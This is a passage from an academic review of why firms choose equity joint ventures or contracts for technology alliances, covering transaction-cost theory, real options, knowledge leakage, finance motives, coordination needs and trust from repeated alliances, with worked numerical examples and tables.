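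A better explanation is that "uncertainty" covers both behavioural uncertainty, the difficulty of telling whether a partner has done what it promised, and technological uncertainty, the difficulty of predicting how a technology will develop. *Make, Buy, or Ally* (2006), a meta-analysis by Inge Geyskens, Jan-Benedict Steenkamp and Nirmalya Kumar, examined them separately. Asset specificity and behavioural uncertainty both made firms more likely to choose hierarchy over the market. Technological uncertainty did not, and was if anything associated with buying from the market.

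A shareholding and a board seat directly address the problem of a partner whose effort the firm cannot observe. But if nobody knows which technology will succeed, ownership may just commit the firm to the wrong one. In research alliances, these two kinds of uncertainty often occur together, because a partner's effort is hardest to judge when the technology is new.

Behavioural uncertainty has become more important in the theory. Hennart, Silverman and colleagues trace this partly to research on multinational companies, which often need to transfer knowledge more than specialised equipment across borders.

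Yadong Luo's study of 188 foreign joint ventures in an emerging market, which Foss describes, also separates kinds of uncertainty. Luo expected opportunism to increase with unstable industry structure, information that partners could not verify and laws they could not enforce, but found links only to the last two. These links were weaker in fast-growing industries, perhaps because partners there had more to gain by continuing the venture. This suggests that unverifiable conduct is a bigger danger than a changing industry. But every alliance in the sample was a joint venture, so the study cannot show whether contracts would have done worse.

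Most of the evidence in the two reviews concerns whether firms make something themselves or buy it. The step from a contract to a joint venture is much smaller than the step from buying to making, so this evidence also applies less directly to a firm choosing between forms of alliance.

### Real options: keeping the stake small

Real-options theory gives a different reason for holding equity. It treats a first investment as buying the right, but not the obligation, to invest more later. The more uncertain the technology, the more this right is worth, since the firm can expand if things go well and stop if they go badly.

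Suppose a drug company can buy a biotechnology firm for $100 million. The firm's technology will turn out to be worth either $180 million or $40 million, with equal probability, so buying now gains $10 million on average. The drug company could instead pay $10 million for a small stake and the right to buy the whole firm for another $100 million once it knows the result. It would buy only after a success, so its average gain would be $30 million, ignoring any resale value of the stake after a failure.

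If the technology were sure to be worth either $115 million or $105 million, its average value would be the same, but waiting would be pointless because the company would buy in both cases. Paying $10 million for the option would wipe out the company's gain.

Timothy Folta's *Governance and Uncertainty* (1998) fits this account. Folta found that technological uncertainty made firms in biotechnology deals favour minority stakes and joint ventures over full acquisition. This is evidence against full acquisition, but not for choosing equity over a contract. A contract can also include an option. For example, Fujitsu could end its programme with Ramtron after missed milestones without having to wind up a company.

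Under transaction-cost theory, however, an option is only as good as the terms that protect it. If the drug company has not fixed the purchase price in advance, the biotechnology firm can raise it after a success, which is a form of hold-up. A small stake is also a weak hostage, so it may do little to stop the investor from taking what it has learned and leaving. The two theories therefore disagree most when a technology is unpredictable and the partner's conduct is hard to observe, because a small stake gives more flexibility but a large one gives more protection. A staged deal may help, with the partners sharing their most valuable knowledge only as their commitments grow.

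### Joint value or least cost?

Zajac and Olsen (1993), in *From Transaction Cost to Transactional Value Analysis*, object to choosing a structure by minimising cost. They argue that the theory grew out of one firm's decision to make or buy, in which only that firm's costs mattered. When two firms form a joint venture, it is unclear whose transaction costs they should minimise. Zajac and Olsen think that firms choose the structure with the greatest expected joint value, and that the cost of guarding against opportunism is only one part of the calculation.

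Their example is two firms racing to bring a new product to market. One structure requires a large commitment but gets the product out much sooner. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a contract would produce $100 million of joint value and cost $10 million to govern, while a joint venture would produce $130 million and cost $25 million. The joint venture would leave the partners $15 million better off despite its higher governance costs.

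Zajac and Olsen argue that transaction-cost theory can't be defended as merely holding value constant to study costs if the two move together. Firms that want to learn from each other, for instance, may need close contact between their staff, which increases both the value of the alliance and the danger of leakage. Zajac and Olsen suggest that it may make more sense to hold transaction costs constant and study value.

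Critics of transaction-cost theory think it neglects how relationships develop. Partners learn what each other wants, settle early conflicts and form expectations about fair conduct. A firm may then choose not to cheat because future business is worth more than the immediate gain. This can reduce the need for formal safeguards, although a partner that expects the relationship to end soon has less reason to behave well.

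Williamson concedes part of the criticism. Zajac and Olsen quote him admitting that he gives "inordinate weight" to transaction costs to make up for earlier neglect. The charge that he considers only one firm is less convincing, because his hostage model, for example, concerns the joint gain of buyer and supplier. Hennart, Silverman and colleagues also state the theory's basic prediction in terms of maximising the gains from interdependence.

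The two approaches can give the same answer. If the partners count the $30 million of value they would lose under the contract as one of its costs, the contract costs $40 million and the joint venture $25 million. The disagreement is then about which differences matter most in practice. To settle it, researchers would have to measure expected value separately from the firms' choices. Otherwise they can use joint value to explain any alliance after the fact, as they once could with transaction cost.

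Williamson argues for putting costs first because "economy is the best strategy". He argues that clever positioning rarely saves a badly organised project and matters mainly to the few firms with market power. He supports this by comparing the losses from waste and price distortion. Suppose an industry sells 100 units and wastes $10 on each. Eliminating the waste saves $1,000. If the price then falls by $10 and sales rise by 20 units, society gains only another $100.

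That comparison is a good reason to take waste seriously, but it does not address Zajac and Olsen's argument about products that one structure would deliver sooner than another. The $100 measures only the benefit of a lower price for an existing product. Zajac and Olsen's case is also incomplete. They claim that expected gains often outweigh transaction costs in joint ventures, but they support this with a hypothetical example and acknowledge that it is an empirical question which of the two matters more.

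## Do firms choose equity when their knowledge is hard to protect?

Transaction-cost theory predicts that firms will choose shared ownership when a partner could take their knowledge and a contract could not stop it. Researchers have tested this mainly by collecting announced alliances and checking whether those with a higher risk of knowledge leakage more often involved equity. They cannot observe this risk directly, so they infer it from proxies such as the type of work or the overlap between the partners' patents.

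### Early evidence from the type of work

Gary Pisano's *Using Equity Participation to Support Exchange* (1989) examined biotechnology alliances. He argued that each partner's contribution of knowledge and technology is hard to measure in joint research. A supply agreement leaves less room for cheating because the contract can list the item's technical specifications. *When is Equity More than Just Financing?*, by Krishnaswami, Pablo and Subramaniam, reports that Pisano found equity more often in alliances whose main purpose was research. Sampson's *Organizational Choice in R&D Alliances* (2004) reports that Pisano also found equity more often in alliances that combined research with other activities than in alliances for research alone.

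Both results fit the theory. A partner that helps develop a product and also manufactures and sells it sees more of the firm's methods, and the contract has to cover more kinds of cheating.

Pisano examined whether firms used equity at all. Oxley's 1997 study covered the whole spectrum from licence to joint venture to see how hierarchical a form firms chose. She expected them to choose more hierarchical forms when an agreement was harder to specify, monitor or enforce, and found strong support for this in a large sample of alliances. Firms did so when the technology was difficult to specify and when the alliance had a wider scope, which makes monitoring harder.

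An alliance's scope can be wide because it covers several technologies or product lines, or because it mixes several activities, such as development and marketing. Oxley also expected monitoring to be harder with more than two partners. The number of pairs of firms between which knowledge can leak rises from one with two partners to ten with five.

These findings show that firms use more hierarchy when contracts are hard to write and police. They are weaker evidence of why, because a project that spans several technologies gives a partner more knowledge to take and is also harder to manage even when everyone is honest.

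### What happens when partners know very different things?

Sampson looked for a case in which protecting knowledge and transferring it easily would lead firms to different choices. The knowledge-based view of the firm, which Kogut and Zander among others developed, is the rival to transaction-cost theory here. It holds that people inside a firm share a language and ways of working, so knowledge moves more easily within a firm than between firms, even if nobody would cheat. A manager can also tell employees to act on knowledge that they don't fully understand. A joint venture has some of these advantages because it resembles a single firm. On this view, a joint venture becomes more useful the more the partners' knowledge differs.

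Transaction-cost theory predicts that, up to a point, partners will favor equity more as their expertise diverges, because firms with the same expertise have little to take from each other and the temptation grows with the difference. But a firm's ability to use what it sees in a partner's field, which economists call absorptive capacity, depends on having some background in that field. A food company's engineers could spend a month in a chip plant and learn very little they could use. When the partners' knowledge is very different, leakage should therefore become less likely, and the partners should return to the cheaper contract.

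Sampson tested this on 232 research alliances that firms in the telecommunications-equipment industry formed between 1991 and 1993. She included only domestic alliances, because firms may form international ones to enter a regulated foreign market. Only 15 of the 232 (6.5%) were equity joint ventures, and the rest were pooling contracts. The share was much higher, 41%, among the 1996 announcements in telecommunications equipment and microelectronics, which were not limited to domestic research. Many joint ventures probably serve other purposes, such as market access.

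To measure how different two partners were, Sampson counted each firm's patents in every class of the American patent system. If **F**₁ and **F**₂ are the two lists of counts, then

diversity = 1 − (**F**₁ · **F**₂) / (|**F**₁| |**F**₂|)

Diversity is 0 when the partners spread their patents across classes in the same proportions, and 1 when they have no class in common. Suppose one firm has 30 patents in antennas and 10 in switches, and its partner has 10 and 30. The top of the fraction is 600 and the bottom is 1,000, so diversity is 1 minus 0.6, or 0.4. It would still be 0.4 if the partner had 100 and 300, because the measure depends only on the share of a firm's patents in each class.

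Sampson then used a probit model, a regression for outcomes with two possible values, to estimate the chance that an alliance was a joint venture. The chance rose with diversity until diversity reached 0.88, then fell. The table below applies her estimates to a two-firm alliance of moderate technical ambition, such as Hewlett-Packard and IBM's project to develop fibre-optic components.

| Diversity | Chance of a joint venture, research only | Chance if the alliance also covers manufacturing, marketing or supply |
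|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Under 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.8 | 7% | 23% |
| 0.88 | 16% | 40% |
| 0.95 | 8% | 26% |
| 1 | 1% | 8% |

The important result is the fall in joint ventures at the bottom of the table, where firms with nothing in common mostly used contracts. This is what one would expect if firms worried about leakage and these firms saw less risk of it. If firms chose joint ventures to make knowledge easier to transfer, those with nothing in common should have needed them most. Sampson concludes that opportunism explains the choice better than difficulty of transfer. Firms may be able to build a common language without shared ownership, for example by putting their engineers in the same building.

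Partners were also more likely to form a joint venture when they aimed at next-generation technology instead of improving an existing one. For partners at the peak of the curve, this raised the estimated chance from 16% to 38%. Having more than two partners made no statistically significant difference, contrary to what Oxley's reasoning implies.

This is a clever test, but it relies on limited data. In 174 of the 232 alliances, diversity was exactly 1, so the rise and most of the fall depend on the other 58. The evidence is borderline, since the estimates for diversity and its square are each about twice their standard errors, and slightly less once Sampson also accounts for the firms' earlier alliances. The model classified 93.5% of the alliances correctly, but guessing "contract" every time would do equally well. The model could still identify the alliances most likely to be joint ventures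 without putting any of them above 50%, but it would be little help in predicting what a particular pair of firms will do.

The measure may also reflect how few patents a firm has, rather than how unfamiliar its partner's knowledge is. A small firm with two or three patents will often share no patent class with its partner, even if its engineers understand the partner's work well. If small firms avoid joint ventures because of the set-up cost, the curve would fall at the far end for reasons unrelated to leakage. Sampson considered grouping related patent classes, which would have produced more variation, but thought any grouping would be arbitrary.

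The knowledge-based view could also explain the fall. Partners with nothing in common may not be trying to learn from each other. If one makes the antenna and the other makes the software, they can agree on how the two parts connect and then work separately. They would then have little need for a joint venture to share knowledge. Sampson acknowledges that her test assumes the partners want each other's knowledge. She controls for the purpose of the alliance, but only with broad categories.

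In *Safeguarding from the Sharks*, the link between overlapping patents and fewer board seats for investors was stronger when the biotechnology firm's technology was especially valuable. This gives some independent support for the idea that a partner must understand knowledge to take it.

### Does weak legal protection lead to more joint ventures?

A firm can also lose knowledge because the law gives it no remedy, so whether a contract is enough to protect a technology depends partly on the country. If courts reliably stop a partner from using a patented process without permission, the owner can license it or share it under a contract. Otherwise, the owner needs some other way to make copying unprofitable.

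The deterrence condition *sL* + *H* + *pD* ≥ *G* shows how equity can make up for weak legal protection. Suppose a partner would gain 30 by copying a process and would owe 50 in damages if it lost in court. In a country where the owner wins seven such cases out of ten, the partner expects to pay 35, so a contract deters it. If the owner wins only two out of ten, the expected damages fall to 10, and the partner must stand to lose another 20 to be deterred. It would lose that amount if it held a one-quarter share in a joint venture that would lose 80 from the copying.

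But shareholders may also need courts to enforce their rights, so a shareholding is a weaker safeguard where all courts are weak. The case for a joint venture is clearest in a country that enforces company law fairly well but protects technology badly.

Testing the argument requires comparing countries, since a sample from a single legal system cannot show the law's effect. In *Institutional environment and the mechanisms of governance*, Oxley (1999) examined how intellectual property protection affects the structure of alliances. Her book on this research, *Governance of International Strategic Alliances*, begins with US-based firms and then compares countries.

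Hagedoorn, Bertrand-Cloodt and van Kranenburg (2005), in *Intellectual property rights and the governance of international R&D partnerships*, compared joint ventures with contractual partnerships in international research. As the theory predicts, firms chose joint ventures over contracts where intellectual property protection was less secure.

The law may be only part of the reason, because countries that protect patents poorly also tend to differ from others in many other ways. Hagedoorn and colleagues accept a reviewer's point that taxes, subsidies and government protection might also affect the choice. For example, a government that subsidises only locally incorporated companies would encourage joint ventures however well it protected patents. Distance may also matter, because a partner on another continent is harder to monitor. In *Distance costs and the degree of inter-partner involvement*,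 Van Kranenburg, Hagedoorn and Lorenz-Orlean therefore examined geographic distance alongside legal protection in a sample of international alliances with exclusive technology agreements.

Hagedoorn and colleagues also found that firms were less likely to use joint ventures in industries where technology changed faster. This may be compatible with Oxley's finding that firms use more hierarchy when technology is hard to specify, even though fast-changing technology is surely hard to specify. Oxley's measure concerns the particular project, while the pace of change concerns the whole industry. A firm may want a board to supervise a vaguely defined project but still avoid tying itself to a company whose technology could be out of date in three years.

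Uncertainty was also associated with less commitment in Boehlje and Akridge (2009), which examined over 400 agreements from 1994 to 1997 in food manufacturing, chemicals, agricultural wholesaling and biotechnology. Firms were more likely to make a large commitment, such as an acquisition or a controlling stake, when uncertainty about technology and resources was lower. This fits real-options theory better than a simple rule that firms need more ownership when contracting is harder. However, a controlling stake is a much bigger commitment than a joint venture, so the finding does not directly contradict Oxley or Sampson.

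### Patents, trade secrets and skills

Partners gain access to patented inventions, trade secrets and skills in different ways, but studies of legal protection tend to treat them alike. A patent application describes the invention publicly, so a partner can read it without any alliance. The owner's protection comes from the right to stop others from using the invention, which depends heavily on patent law and on the owner's chance of noticing and proving an infringement.

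A trade secret has value only while others do not know it. The law may punish someone who steals it, but in an alliance the owner shares it voluntarily. Strong patent law does little to help the owner, who depends on a confidentiality clause and on being able to prove that the partner's new product came from the secret and not from the partner's own research.

Tacit know-how is harder still to protect by law, because engineers who have spent a year working with another firm's best people keep the skills they learned. A joint venture gives their employer a reason not to use those skills against the venture, at least while it owns shares. But it also has the two firms' engineers work together, which spreads the skills and may make cheating easier.

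This distinction affects how much the cross-country evidence can show. Hagedoorn and colleagues thank Walter Park, who co-wrote a cross-national study of patent rights, for supplying data on legal protection. If their measure mainly reflects patents, it captures the protection of secrets and skills only to the extent that countries with strong patent protection also protect those well. Sampson's measure has a similar problem. It uses patents to identify a firm's expertise, but the knowledge most at risk may be what the firm never patented. She defends the measure by citing research in which firms' patents were closely correlated with their unpatentable inventions.

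Firms do not seem to regard contracts and intellectual property rights as alternatives. Hagedoorn and Ridder (2012), in *Open innovation, contracts, and intellectual property rights*, interviewed and surveyed firms that practise open innovation, which means developing technology with outsiders instead of in-house. These firms strongly preferred formal contracts, which they used to both monitor and control the work, and they still considered intellectual property rights highly relevant.

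A firm can also share less. Oxley and Sampson (2004) argue that even a joint venture may not reduce the risk of leakage enough, and that partners can respond by narrowing the scope of the alliance. Two competitors might develop a component together but keep manufacturing separate. This complicates studies of how firms choose between joint ventures and contracts. If firms narrow their riskiest alliances until a contract is safe enough, researchers will find contracts where they expected joint ventures, even though the firms were worried about leakage.

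### Does equity buy information or supply money?

Firms may hold equity to find out what a partner's technology is worth, whether or not they fear being cheated. The argument so far has assumed that they hold it for protection. A drug company can hardly judge a biotechnology firm's science from outside, and owning shares may help it learn more before it decides whether to expand the project, license the results or buy the whole firm. *Equity links and information acquisition in biotechnology alliances* (2006) connects equity with this motive.

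Owning shares does not guarantee access to this information. In *Safeguarding from the Sharks*, investors often had no board seat, and they were less likely to have one if they also had alliances with the biotechnology firm's competitors. A drug company may ask for equity to get information, but the terms it gets still reflect the biotechnology firm's fear that its knowledge will leak.

A firm may also sell equity to a partner to pay for research. A young firm with good prospects but no profits can find it hard to borrow, and if outside investors cannot judge its science, they may undervalue its shares. An alliance partner can judge the science better because it works with the firm, and the firm may reveal its secrets more readily to one partner than to the stock market.

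Krishnaswami and colleagues compared this explanation with two others. One is that equity fills gaps in the contract, as Pisano had argued. The other is that equity reassures a weak partner that a strong one will not use its bargaining power to force new terms. They studied 759 alliances between publicly traded US firms from 1989 to 1997. In about 13% of the alliances, one partner bought a minority stake in the other. These were not joint ventures.

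The evidence for a finance motive is strong. The firms selling shares averaged $784 million in assets and 3.9 years of age, while the buyers averaged about $26 billion and 19.4 years. In 92% of the equity alliances, the smaller partner was the seller. Small, young firms don't necessarily need money, but Krishnaswami and colleagues also compared these smaller partners with the smaller partners in alliances without equity. The two groups had similar growth prospects, but the firms in equity alliances had negative cash flow and little ability to cover interest payments.

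They also found that equity was about twice as common, or more, when the smaller partner was in a weak position.

| Smaller partner's characteristic | Share of alliances with equity when it is low | Share when it is high |
|---|---|---|
| Market share | 15.2% | 7.5% |
| Age | 16.1% | 6.1% |
| Size | 15.7% | 7% |

Krishnaswami and colleagues take this as evidence about bargaining power, but the same figures would appear if equity were only a source of money, since small young firms are also short of cash. A prediction more specific to bargaining power was that equity would be more common in alliances with small firms in competitive industries, which should have less power to negotiate, but it was not.

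Money cannot be the only reason firms choose equity, because the type of work made a large difference. Nearly a fifth of technology alliances involved equity, compared with less than 5% of alliances for marketing, supply or licensing alone. A firm's need for cash does not depend on the purpose of the alliance. Cash-poor firms may mostly form technology alliances, however, and a simple comparison of groups cannot rule this out. Krishnaswami and colleagues also ran regressions that considered several characteristics together, and they conclude that gaps in the contract, unequal bargaining power and shortage of cash all contribute to the choice of equity.

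When these deals were announced, the share price of the firm selling equity rose by 14.76% more than would otherwise be expected. Earlier research had found a rise of only about 2.2% when a firm bought a stake in another without an alliance. Krishnaswami and colleagues suggest that investors expected the equity stake to make the alliance work better, and valued this as well as the money. That is plausible, but investors may also have taken a large company's willingness to invest as a sign that the science was good, which would support the information explanation.

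The state of the stock market affects alliances too. *Do Equity Financing Cycles Matter?* examined 200 agreements that biotechnology firms signed between 1980 and 1995. In theory, a small firm should sometimes keep control of a project but cannot insist on it when it has no other source of money. The agreements' performance did depend on how much outside finance was available. If a drug company gets more control in a bad year for biotechnology shares, the terms reflect the small firm's lack of alternatives as well as the hazards of the project.

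Protection and finance would be easiest to tell apart in the unusual firms that need only one of them. A small firm with plenty of cash and hard-to-protect research should still sell equity to its partner if the purpose is protection, but not if it is finance. A cash-poor firm in a simple marketing alliance should sell equity only if the purpose is finance. Finance also explains Sampson's results less naturally than those of Krishnaswami and colleagues, because both partners in a joint venture put resources into a new company, whereas the buyer of a minority stake puts money directly into the other firm.

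### How far do these studies support the theory?

The best-supported finding is that firms use more equity when they do research, when the technology is ambitious and when the alliance covers several activities. Pisano, Oxley, Sampson, and Krishnaswami and colleagues all report some version of this, using different industries and different definitions of equity. The evidence that firms do this because they fear losing knowledge is weaker and comes mainly from Sampson's curve and the comparisons between countries.

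None of these studies measures leakage directly. Sampson classified the ambition of each project from a short description in a commercial database. One of her examples of a modest project is 3M and IBM's plan to adapt a 3M tape cartridge for IBM's products. That project may have exposed a valuable manufacturing method, but nobody could tell from the description. Such errors usually make a real effect look smaller, but they are more serious when the measure also captures something else that leads firms to choose equity.

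The databases have gaps too. Sampson's database drew on regulatory filings, news reports and trade journals, but firms do not have to announce their alliances. Joint ventures may be over-represented because a new company is probably more newsworthy than a contract between two research departments. Krishnaswami and colleagues required both partners to have publicly traded shares, which excludes the private start-ups that probably need a partner's money most. No database includes the alliances that firms judged too dangerous to form. If the greatest hazards prevent alliances altogether, studies of signed deals will underestimate how much firms care about leakage.

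In *Alliances and performance*, Oxley (2009) critiqued her 1997 article in light of later work. A study of which alliance form firms choose doesn't measure performance. Firms may choose joint ventures for risky projects because managers believe in them or lawyers recommend them, even if the joint ventures protect nothing. To find out whether the choice was right, researchers have to compare results, as Sampson did in her study of 464 alliances.

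A more basic problem is that the features these studies use to measure hazard also make work harder to organise. Partners who develop, manufacture and sell a new technology together must make many decisions and coordinate their schedules. They might want a joint board and a single general manager even if they trusted each other completely. Gulati and Singh argued in 1998 that such coordination needs influence the choice of structure, along with the fear of losing knowledge.

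## Are joint ventures chosen for coordination rather than protection?

In *The architecture of cooperation*, Gulati and Singh (1998) attribute coordination costs to the complexity of the work and to tasks in one firm that depend on tasks in the other. The partners have to decide who does what, in which order, and what to change when one of them falls behind.

A joint venture can make coordination easier even if nobody would ever cheat. Its general manager has the authority to choose between two designs. Its staff can develop routines that suit the project, such as a single way of recording test results, and can take disputes to the board. Under a pooling contract, two programme managers of equal rank may have to negotiate each of these things. In transaction-cost theory, the same managers and board are useful because they make cheating harder, so the choice of a joint venture is by itself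 weak evidence of why the partners wanted one.

### Cooperation and coordination

In *The Two Facets of Collaboration*, Gulati, Wohlgezogen and Zhelyazkov (2012) distinguish cooperation from coordination. Cooperation means partners pursue agreed goals and keep to a shared understanding of what each will contribute and receive. It fails when a partner free rides, takes knowledge or resorts to hold-up. Coordination is the "alignment or adjustment of partners' actions to achieve jointly determined goals". It fails when everyone overlooks a crucial task, when people or equipment turn up at the wrong time, or when two pieces of work don't fit together.

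Suppose one firm designs a chip for a 3-volt supply while its partner builds a circuit board that delivers 5 volts. Both firms assigned good engineers and hid nothing, but they lost months of work. Larger shareholdings would have given both more reason to avoid the mismatch, but neither knew about it.

Gulati and colleagues trace coordination failures partly to bounded rationality, which also explains why contracts have gaps. People tend to underestimate how much one task depends on another. Engineers from different companies may also understand the same task differently, and firms find it hard to change their routines and equipment even when they agree they should.

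Senior managers and lawyers often manage cooperation, while more junior managers and employees handle coordination. The people who negotiate the legal form may therefore know little about which tasks will interfere with each other. Most studies also focus on one of the two problems and implicitly treat the other as solved or trivial, according to *The Two Facets of Collaboration*.

### Three kinds of interdependence

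How much coordination an alliance needs depends on how its tasks are connected. The standard classification of these connections comes from James Thompson's *Organizations in Action* (1967).

With pooled interdependence, each partner works separately and contributes to a common result. Two drug companies, for example, might sell the same medicine in different countries. They need only a few common rules, such as what dose to put on the label, and a simple contract can state them.

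With sequential interdependence, one partner's output is the other's input. A biotechnology firm might make an active ingredient that a drug company turns into tablets. The tablet line stops if the ingredient arrives late, so the partners need to agree on a delivery schedule as well as a specification. They need a more detailed contract, and perhaps the buyer also takes a minority stake in the supplier, with a board seat, so that it can see the supplier's production plans.

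With reciprocal interdependence, each partner's output is an input for the other. One chip maker might design a memory cell while another develops the process for manufacturing it. A change to the cell requires a change to the process, which may require another change to the cell. The partners can't schedule these changes in advance, so they have to adjust as they go. The coordination argument for a joint venture is strongest here, because a single manager can make the decisions quickly.

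Interdependence and structure match only approximately. Ramtron and Fujitsu's project presumably involved much reciprocal work, yet they used a contract, as did AMD and UMC. Gulati and colleagues point out that a detailed contract can also assign roles, set up channels for information and include contingency plans.

A joint venture may make some coordination harder. Its employees can feel loyal to both the venture and the parent that sent them, and they may answer to managers in both. If the project depends on engineers who stay at the parent companies, a separate company adds another boundary between them. Gulati and colleagues leave open whether alliances that need a lot of coordination do best with formal hierarchy or with something more flexible and closer to the parents.

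### Does coordination displace protection?

Gulati and Singh tested their argument on alliance announcements from three industries worldwide over 20 years. They classified alliance structures by the strength of their hierarchical controls, then examined which features of an alliance explained the structure firms chose. They conclude that both anticipated coordination costs and concerns about appropriation influenced how much hierarchy firms used.

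The need to coordinate therefore helps explain why firms choose joint ventures, but the result gives no reason to drop fear of cheating from the explanation. It also concerns what firms expected at the start. An announcement may show that two firms will develop and manufacture a product together, but not how many decisions they later had to make jointly or whether either of them cheated.

### Why the two explanations are hard to separate

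Complex joint work also makes cheating harder to detect. When the drug company receives a bad batch of ingredient, it can test the batch and knows who made it. When the two chip makers' test chips fail, the cell designers and process engineers can blame each other's work. Either firm could have sent its weaker people, and the other couldn't prove it. Constant contact between the engineers also increases the risk of leakage.

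A firm can mistake its partner's confusion for cheating. A partner that misreads the schedule and misses a deadline causes the same delay as one that moves its staff to its own project. If the firm assumes it was cheated and holds back its best engineers in response, a coordination failure becomes a cooperation failure.

A small model shows the difficulty for researchers. Suppose a joint venture saves *a* for each unit of appropriation hazard *h* and *b* for each unit of coordination need *c*, and costs *F* more than a contract to run. Firms choose it when

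*ah* + *bc* > *F*

Suppose that complexity, *x*, raises both problems equally, so that *h* = *c* = *x*. The condition becomes (*a* + *b*)*x* > *F*. If *F* is 12 and firms switch to joint ventures once *x* passes 4, a researcher can work out that *a* + *b* = 3. But the data fit equally well whether only protection matters (*a* = 3, *b* = 0) or only coordination does (*a* = 0, *b* = 3), and data on more alliances of the same kind would not distinguish the two.

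The link between research and joint ventures also has two possible explanations. Pisano and Oxley attributed it to the difficulty of monitoring a partner, but Gulati and colleagues observe that it could also arise because research partners depend on each other in complex and ambiguous ways.

The model is also too simple, because the two problems interact. *The Two Facets of Collaboration* proposes that better coordination increases the benefit of better cooperation, and vice versa. Suppose a project's value is 100 times the share of promised effort that the partners deliver, times the share of their work that fits together. Raising effort from 50% to 100% then adds 25 if half the work fits together, but 50 if all of it does. A safeguard against free riding would therefore be worth most to partners who are already well coordinated, and an estimate of its average effect would not show this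 difference.

### What evidence could separate them?

The most useful alliances for a test would be those in which one problem is serious and the other is not.

| Alliance | Prediction if firms want protection | Prediction if firms want coordination |
|---|---|---|
| A partner runs one routine test on a valuable, unpatented compound | Equity, if a contract cannot prevent copying | A contract |
| Two builders use ordinary methods on a crowded site, and each can easily inspect the other's work | A contract | A joint venture |

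Comparisons between countries come close to the first case. A country's patent law affects what a partner could gain by copying but has no obvious effect on how hard it is to schedule joint work. So Hagedoorn and colleagues' finding on weak legal protection is some of the better evidence for a separate protection motive, despite the possible influence of taxes and subsidies.

Factors that affect only coordination are harder to find. Distance and different languages make joint work more difficult, but they also make a partner harder to watch. Gulati found in 1995 that earlier alliances between the same firms made a joint venture less likely, but this could be because the firms trusted each other more or because they had already learned to work together.

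Minority stakes offer a partial test of the coordination argument. An investor with a small stake and no board seat has no authority over the other firm's daily work, so the stake does little to coordinate the two firms. Most investors in the biotechnology partnerships that Devarakonda and Reuer studied were in this position. Protection, information or finance explains these stakes better than coordination does. The coordination argument is much more plausible for a joint venture with its own managers and staff.

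Gulati and colleagues report that Bart Vanneste and Phanish Puranam counted different types of contract clause separately in 2010 and found that only the coordination clauses became more numerous as partners gained experience of each other. This suggests that firms do not write detailed contracts purely out of distrust, since the extra detail concerned how to organise the work. Outside lawyers often draft the clauses against cheating as boilerplate, whereas the firms' own managers tend to know what the coordination clauses should contain.

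Some clauses serve both coordination and protection. A quarterly review like Ramtron and Fujitsu's lets the partners adjust their plans and also reveals who has fallen short. This evidence is also about the content of contracts, so it shows that firms plan for coordination but not that they form joint ventures to achieve it.

Experiments can vary incentives while holding other conditions constant. In *The Role of Incentives and Communication in Strategic Alliances*, Agarwal, Croson and Mahoney (2010) paired participants at random in a simulated alliance and varied both their economic incentives and whether they could communicate. Random pairing matters because real firms choose their partners and structures for reasons that may also affect the outcome. The paper illustrates the underlying problem with two games in which each firm decides whether to cooperate.

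| | Firm's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma | Firm's payoff in the assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 170 | 170 |
| Only its partner cooperates | 190 | 120 |
| Only the firm itself cooperates | 110 | 100 |
| Neither cooperates | 120 | 110 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a firm does better by not cooperating, whatever its partner does, whereas in the assurance game it does better by cooperating as long as its partner will. The risk in the assurance game is that each firm holds back because it doubts the other. With these numbers, that doubt would have to be quite strong, because a firm does better on average by cooperating whenever the chance that its partner will cooperate is more than one in six.

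Agarwal and colleagues found that aligned incentives were necessary for success but not sufficient, and that communication brought further gains. This supports the claim that partners need more than a shared interest in the result. It supports Gulati and Singh less strongly, because in both games the players decide whether to contribute. In the terms of *The Two Facets of Collaboration*, that is a cooperation problem, even though economists call the bad outcome of an assurance game a coordination failure. The chip and the circuit board, by contrast, failed to match even though both firms had contributed fully.

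A computer simulation can more directly represent how tasks fit together, and can run the same alliance under several structures, which real firms never do. Aggarwal, Siggelkow and Singh (2011) used one to compare how well alliances perform under different forms of governance. The results depended on both the pattern of interdependence and the firms' ability to search for better solutions. Different patterns created different needs for coordination and for exploration (trying new approaches). More interdependence may therefore not always call for more hierarchy, since a structure that coordinates two firms may also stop either of them from trying something new. But a simulation's results follow from its assumptions, and cannot show why real firms chose the structures they did.

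### Alliances with many partners

Adding partners makes both problems worse. Gulati and colleagues warn that having several partners, or very different ones, can create more coordination issues than even capable managers can handle. If every partner deals directly with every other, *n* partners need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, but they need only *n* if they all deal with one central manager.

| Partners | Direct links | Links through a central manager |
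|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | 45 | 10 |

By this count, a central manager saves nothing until there are four partners, then saves more with each additional partner. Larger groups also face more free riding and leakage. Both coordination and protection should therefore make joint ventures more attractive to larger groups, yet Sampson found no significant effect of having more than two partners.

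Partners can appoint a central manager without founding a company, by signing a contract that puts one of them, or an outsider, in charge of the schedule. This manager is likely to have less authority than the head of a joint venture, because the engineers still depend on their own employers for pay and promotion. That may not matter much if the partners can divide the work cleanly. But when the work is reciprocal, so that each partner depends on what the others produce, they may need staff who answer to the project, and a joint venture can employ such staff directly. The need for common staff does not by itself explain why the partners would also tie their returns to the venture's profits.

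## Can trust from earlier alliances replace equity?

Firms often form several alliances with the same partner. In *Does Familiarity Breed Trust*, Gulati (1995) criticised transaction-cost research for treating each alliance as independent of the others. He argued that repeated alliances build trust between firms, which "reduces the imperative to use equity" as protection. The firms can then rely on a contract and save the cost of a joint board.

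Firms that had allied with each other before were less likely to use equity in a new alliance, according to Gulati's study of 2,400 alliances, as reported in *The devil you know?*, a review of research on repeated alliances by Valdés-Llaneza and García-Canal (2015). The study covered alliances that American, European and Japanese firms formed between 1970 and 1989 in biopharmaceuticals, new materials and cars. Gulati could not observe trust, so he used earlier alliances between the same partners as a proxy for it. Alliances with shared research were more likely to involve equity, as transaction-cost theory predicts. The hazards of an alliance therefore seem to depend on the partners' history as well as on the project.

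### Good character or future business?

Puranam and Vanneste (2009), in *Trust and Governance*, define trust as the expectation that a partner will not behave opportunistically, even when the victim could not detect it. This is a belief about the partner's character. But a firm may also expect honest conduct because the partner would lose future business by cheating. Following Williamson, they suggest calling this second expectation "assurance".

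Earlier alliances can support trust in two ways, by showing how a partner behaves and by suggesting that more business will follow. When the relationship is about to end, an honest partner should stay honest, but one that cares only about future business has no reason to.

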